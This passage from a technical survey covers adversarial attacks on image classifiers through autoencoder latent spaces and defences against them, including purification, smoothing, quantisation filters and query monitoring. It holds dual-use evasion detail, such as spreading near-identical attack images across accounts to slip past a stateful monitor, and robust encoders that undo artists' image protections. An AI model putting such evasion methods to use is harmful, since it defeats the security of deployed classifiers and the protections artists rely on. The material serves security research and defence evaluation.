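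The decoder has to use every layer for this to work. In an earlier design, it read only the bottom layer, and the penalty did not give the same robustness. Willetts and colleagues suspect that the attacker could match that layer and ignore the others.

They then trained small classifiers on the codes and attacked the autoencoder, aiming each image at a target picture with a different label. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, so any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

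| Autoencoder | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

The improvement is considerable, but these classifiers are weak to begin with. The attack also used λ = 1 for every model, so part of the difference may come from the size of the changes.

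A VQ-VAE's encoder adds no noise, so by this argument it should be easy to attack. The codebook may compensate a little, because neighbouring embeddings often share a code.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returns to adversarial training, fine-tuning the encoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE while keeping the decoder frozen. An inner attack alters each photograph by up to 8/255 to spoil its reconstruction, measured by squared error and LPIPS. The encoder is then trained so that the frozen decoder reconstructs the unaltered photograph from the altered one. A second loss term keeps the codes of unaltered images close to those from before fine-tuning, much as the reference to θ₀ does for UniTok.

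They tested the new encoder on pictures treated with PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, which add faint perturbations to protect pictures from unauthorised use by image generators. With the original encoder, PhotoGuard spoiled attempts to edit a picture. With the new one, the edits were much closer to those of the unprotected picture. The statistical difference between the two sets of edits, measured by FID, fell from 221 to 68. A robust encoder can therefore undo a protection that an artist relies on. The tools were presumably aimed at the original encoder, so these figures don't show how well the new one would resist an attack computed on it. The tests did not include a classifier.

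### Which systems a robust encoder protects

In all these encoder tests, the attacked system took its input from the encoder that the defender had made robust. The VQ-VAE attack normally targets a classifier that takes pixels, and only the attacker uses the encoder. In that case, fine-tuning a public tokenizer does not protect the classifier, because the attacker can keep a copy of the old, fragile weights.

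The attack's first step changes the classifier's preference for "sea lion" by η · (J g) · r, where J and r come from the attacker's copy of the encoder and g is the classifier's gradient. Releasing a better encoder doesn't change J, r or g. Adversarial training of the classifier changes g, so the owner of a pixel classifier has to train the classifier itself to resist the attack.

A system that does read tokens is better protected if its owner swaps in the robust encoder, because an attacker with only the old weights then needs the attack to transfer from one encoder to the other. That should be harder than attacking the robust encoder directly, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did.

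A public robust encoder might even help someone attack a pixel classifier. It responds less to faint patterns, so closing the latent gap should take larger changes that add something recognisable from the target picture. These changes would be easier to see but might transfer better to the classifier. Running the same alignment on the original and the fine-tuned UniTok, at equal LPIPS distance, would show whether they do.

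## Cleaning, quantising and screening the input

The owner of a pixel classifier can also defend it by filtering its input, without changing its weights. Some filters clean every image, some round its values to a limited set, and others reject images that look suspicious. A filter that stops an attacker who doesn't know about it may fail against one who does, so test results depend heavily on what the attacker knew.

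### Denoisers and diffusion models

The simplest way to purify an image is to run it through a denoiser, a network trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. A denoiser that minimises only pixel error may leave a faint remnant of the attack that still changes the label. The High-level Representation Guided Denoiser (HGD) therefore learns to match the classifier's features or logits for the cleaned image to those for the unattacked original. The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) also learns to match a network's features for attacked and unattacked images, but needs no labels.

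Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, instead drown the attack in random noise and then remove the noise. Their method, DiffPure, starts by computing

x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n

where x′ is the submitted image, n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α sets the mix. At α = 0.9, for example, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A pretrained diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the result goes to the classifier.

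Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images shrinks as more noise is added. But the proof holds for any two distributions, including pictures of pugs and pictures of sea lions, so enough noise also makes different classes indistinguishable. The owner has to choose a noise level that hides small local changes but leaves the overall structure visible.

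DiffPure was tested against attackers who could compute gradients through the whole process. Under AutoAttack, it was more accurate than adversarially trained classifiers by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. It led by up to 36 points against kinds of attack those classifiers had not been trained on. Later tests with stronger attacks were less favourable.

### Voting over noisy copies

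Randomised smoothing adds noise too, but doesn't remove it. It makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. In return for the extra computation, the owner gets a certificate, a guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the answer. The usual certificate, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, covers any change with an L2 size below

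R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

The certificate holds regardless of how the attacker found the change or what they knew about the defence, so it would also apply to latent alignment. But R is small. In a 224 by 224 image, changing every colour value by less than half a step out of 255 gives an L2 distance of 0.64. The changes in *Latent Transfer Attack* have an L2 distance of about 30 in an image of that size. Smoothing may still return the right label for such an image, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

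### Five defences against a latent attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* provides the closest test of these defences. Its untargeted attack uses a surrogate classifier's loss to search an autoencoder's latent space. The table gives attack success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The "No defence" column averages the rates over the nine ordinary classifiers from the earlier comparison.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | HGD | NRP | Smoothing | DiffPure |
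|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 83.4% | 44.8% | 67.5% | 52.8% | 32.9% | 21.9% |
| BFA | 83.9% | 44.8% | 77.4% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 26.9% |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 40.9% | 25.2% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 15.9% |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 46.5% | 38.5% | 47.0% | 40.6% | 35.5% |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | 89.9% | 57.6% | 91.3% | 77.3% | 64.1% | 63.9% |

HGD hardly affected the latent attack. DiffPure stopped most P2FA and BFA images, but nearly two-thirds of the latent attack's images still fooled the classifier. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the latent attack succeeded 88.1% of the time against DiffPure.

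Adversarial training may have been the best defence in this table, although its results look mediocre. The four other attacks differ greatly in strength, yet all succeeded 41% to 47% of the time against it, so these classifiers probably get about 40% of the photographs wrong without any attack. The paper doesn't report each defence's error rate on unaltered photographs, but the success rate of GI-FGSM, the weakest attack against every defence, is a rough upper limit. The latent attack's success rate was higher than GI-FGSM's by 17 percentage points against adversarial training, 35 against smoothing, 40 against NRP, 48 against DiffPure and 66 against HGD.

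The paper's explanation is again that the attack's changes are low-frequency, which makes them hard for a purifier to separate from the image. This makes sense for DiffPure. The Gaussian noise it adds is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their contrast in slow variations. These survive the noise, while the diffusion model has to regenerate much of the fine detail. Purification therefore removes an attack in the fine detail but leaves one in the shading. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that diffusion purification relies on the assumption that the attack behaves like noise, which smooth changes don't fit.

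DiffAttack's results also fit the explanation. It transfers much worse than P2FA when there is no defence. With DiffPure, however, it keeps about 70% of its success rate, as the latent attack does, while P2FA keeps only about a quarter.

However, the size of the changes could explain much of the same pattern, because larger changes should survive cleaning better at any frequency. The latent attack's root-mean-square change was about 20 steps, which exceeded its stated budget of 16/255. DiffAttack's was about 17 and P2FA's was between 11 and 12.

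None of these attacks took the defences into account, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Any wrong label also counted as a success. Cleaning may hinder an attacker who needs a specific label, such as "sea lion", more than these results suggest, because removing part of the change could leave the image with some other wrong label.

### When a defence only hides the gradient

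A defence can look strong merely because the attacker's gradients stop being useful. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these gradients obfuscated in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and describe three causes and a way to get around each.

Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable derivative. The attacker can run the real defence on the forward pass and copy the gradient past it unchanged on the backward pass, as VQ-VAE training does with the codebook lookup. This works because a purifier's output looks much like its input.

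Other defences are random, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.

A defence can also run the image through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker can then limit the search to images that the defence leaves unchanged, and skip the steps.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, kept only 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Smooth denoisers are often no harder to break, because the attacker can treat the denoiser and classifier as one network and compute its gradient directly. This probably applies to HGD and NRP.

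The paper lists five warning signs. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Random search may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The success rate may not rise with a larger perturbation budget, or may stay below 100% even with no limit on the perturbation. But a defence without these signs isn't necessarily sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network.

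Latent alignment never uses the defended classifier's gradients, so hiding them offers no protection against it. The filter has to remove the change itself.

Diffusion purifiers are hard to test properly because they are random, take many steps and need a lot of memory to differentiate. *DiffAttack* (2023), a different method from the attack of the same name in the table, addresses these three problems and reports successful attacks on such purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that, under PGD with exact gradients through the whole process, DiffPure and a similar method, GDMP, did worse than their developers had claimed.

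DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes low-frequency changes guided by perceptual measures such as LPIPS. *TARO* (2026) reports that it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure, in three trials on 64 images. *TARO*'s own purifier remained substantially more robust.

DiffBreak supports the low-frequency explanation. To survive purification, a latent attack would need smooth, perceptually guided changes like DiffBreak's. But DiffBreak finds these changes using gradients through the purifier and the classifier. Latent alignment doesn't have these gradients, so it may well produce fine patterns that DiffPure removes easily.

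### Rounding the change away

The owner can also use a VQ-VAE as the filter by encoding the submitted image, looking up the codes and classifying the decoder's reconstruction. If the attack moves the embeddings too little to change any code, the reconstruction stays the same.

*Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) introduces a filter of this kind, LQ-VAE, which quantises with a fixed rule instead of a learned codebook. Each of the encoder's 64 outputs becomes +1 if it lies between −0.674 and 0.674, and −1 otherwise, which makes the two values equally likely. During training, a penalty limits how strongly the encoder responds to changes in the image.

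They calculate that an attack of size 0.3 moves each latent number by at most 0.03. This has a 1.9% chance of flipping a given bit, so the chance of exactly six flips among the 64 bits is about 0.1%. That seems too optimistic, because the calculation treats the limit for one pixel as the size of the whole change. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, which could move a latent number by up to 0.84 under the same limit on the encoder's response. In practice, about 90% of the MNIST digits altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack had fewer than 6% of their bits flipped.

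The table gives percentage accuracy. The first two columns are for classifiers without the LQ-VAE filter, and the other three are for classifiers with it. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and its classifiers had to predict the person's gender.

| Dataset | No filter, no attack | No filter, attacked | LQ-VAE, attack on classifier | LQ-VAE, attack on surrogate | LQ-VAE, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
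| MNIST | 99.1 | 13.7 | 93.8 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0 | 8.1 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 57.4 |
| CelebA | 96.0 | 7.4 | 74.0 | 83.8 | not tested |

The last column is the only one in which the attacker knew about the filter and computed gradients through it, using a smooth function in place of the rounding. That test used FGSM, which takes a single step. Athalye and colleagues note that approximate gradients often need more steps than exact ones, so an attack with many steps would probably have done more damage. The paper is also inconsistent, saying first that the rounding makes gradient attacks on the defence impossible and later that the defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

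In *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, Dong and Mao (2023) make a new codebook for every image. They cut the image into patches, add noise and group similar patches. They average each group to get a code, then replace each patch with the nearest code. In a second version the patches overlap, and each pixel becomes a weighted average of its values in the patches that contain it. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

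| Defence | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART (adversarial training) | 83.1 | 57.6 | 32.2 |
| Rounding single pixels, 10 codes | 82.6 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Separate 2 by 2 patches, 20 codes | 73.7 | 53.5 | 37.8 |
| Overlapping 4 by 4 patches, 25 codes | 77.6 | 68.0 | 62.0 |

The overlapping version did nearly twice as well as adversarial training at 16/255. Dong and Mao call the attack white-box, but don't say whether it computed gradients through the quantiser or only through the classifier. If it used only the classifier, the attack didn't account for the defence, which could explain why doubling the perturbation budget lowered the overlapping version's score by only six points.

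They also give a theoretical guarantee, which depends on how much an attack changes the distribution of the quantiser's random outputs. They had to estimate this change numerically, and the estimate varied a lot with the settings used. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the certificate that smoothing gives for an individual image.

Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda (2025), in *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space*, applied an ordinary VQ-VAE to radio signals. It turns a signal of 1,024 samples into 64 tokens from a codebook of 128 codes, picking the codes at random with nearer ones more likely. The classifier sorted signals into six types and made no errors on unaltered ones.

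Garuso and colleagues attacked this classifier with FGSM and PGD, then had it classify the VQ-VAE's reconstructions of the attacked signals. This restored much of the lost accuracy up to ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.3, it protected only one of the six types against PGD, but the permitted change was then larger than the signals' standard deviation of about 0.25, so simpler tests would catch it. The attacks did not take the VQ-VAE into account, so this study also does not show how well the filter would work against an attacker who knew about it.

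### When attacker and defender both use a VQ-VAE

In almost all of these tests, the attack was aimed at the classifier, and any change to the code was a side effect. Latent alignment changes the code on purpose. Suppose it moves an embedding from 0.05 to 0.52, and the target's embedding is at 0.55. In the toy codebook, with codes at 0 and 1, both embeddings round to 1, so rounding helps the attacker by removing the remaining gap.

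A filter that uses the attacker's VQ-VAE could therefore make misclassification more likely. The classifier might label the altered pug correctly if it received the image directly, but the filter would pass it a reconstruction that looks like a sea lion. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' UniTok reconstructions, for instance, showed the target.

Fan and colleagues, who fooled a classifier by changing a single codebook index, give a related reason for doubt. They note that most pixel attacks hide their changes in redundant parts of the image, and compression such as JPEG can remove some of these changes. A changed index is part of the compressed image, so the decoder reproduces its effect.

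The defender is more likely to succeed with a different autoencoder from the attacker's, especially one they trained themselves and keep private. The attack then has to transfer to the defender's encoder, and patterns that exploit only the attacker's encoder should move the defender's embeddings less. Replacing each embedding with its nearest codebook entry can remove some of the remaining shift.

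No one seems to have published a test of a VQ-VAE filter against latent alignment, whether the filter uses the attack's encoder or a different one. The test would be easy to run, because a researcher could make the attack images once and pass them through any number of filters.

### Screening single images

The owner can also refuse to classify suspicious images. One test encodes and decodes the image x and measures the reconstruction error

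d(x, D(E(x)))

with LPIPS or another distance. An autoencoder that has learned from ordinary photographs should reconstruct them fairly well, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. The threshold can't be very low, because the reconstruction of an unaltered photograph also differs from the original. For the autoencoder in *Latent Transfer Attack*, the average LPIPS distance was 0.118.

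A VQ-VAE that would be dangerous for cleaning inputs may be useful for screening them by reconstruction error. If the defender happens to use the attacker's encoder, an attacked image of a pug is reconstructed as something like a sea lion, so the error should be large. The attacker can reduce the error by closing less of the gap between the image's latent representation and the target's, but that weakens the attack. With a different autoencoder, the reconstruction may still show a pug and not reveal the attack.

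An attacker who submits a decoder's output has the opposite problem, because autoencoders tend to reconstruct generated pictures better than photographs. Some detectors of AI-generated images therefore look for an unusually small reconstruction error. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found that attackers who know this principle can defeat such detectors.

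The codes might also reveal an attack. Garuso and colleagues compared each radio signal's tokens before and after an attack using the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where the token changed, and the set distance, which counts the codes that appeared in only one version. For one type of signal, a strong attack changed relatively few tokens but replaced them with codes that normally never appear in such signals.

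A defender can't compute either distance without the original signal, but they can check for unusual codes. This check should work best against attacks that push the encoding away from its starting point in any direction. Latent alignment moves the encoding towards that of a real photograph, so the codes should look increasingly normal as the attack succeeds. Garuso and colleagues left building a detector to future work, so it is unclear how well the check would work even against simpler attacks.

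### Watching for repeated queries

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) look for suspicious sequences of images instead of suspicious individual images. Label-only attacks submit thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture, which ordinary users rarely do.

Their monitor encodes each query with a network that gives similar images similar codes, and stores the codes for each account. For every new query, it computes the average distance from the query's code to the k nearest codes stored for that account. If this average is too small, the service can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would falsely flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They also tested attackers who knew about the monitor and disguised their queries, and report that the defence still worked.

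Latent alignment runs entirely on the attacker's own computer, and the attacker then submits one image. The monitor cannot detect the attack because there are no earlier queries for that image to resemble. Chen and colleagues say that their method cannot detect attacks without queries. They suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial images computed on other networks.

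An attacker who tries ten values of λ on the same pug runs a slightly greater risk of detection, because the ten images are nearly identical. The risk depends on k, the number of neighbours the monitor averages over. If k is three, the fourth image already has a suspiciously small average distance to its neighbours, but if k is fifty, the other stored images may keep the average above the threshold. The attacker can also spread the ten images over several accounts, since the monitor compares only queries from the same account.
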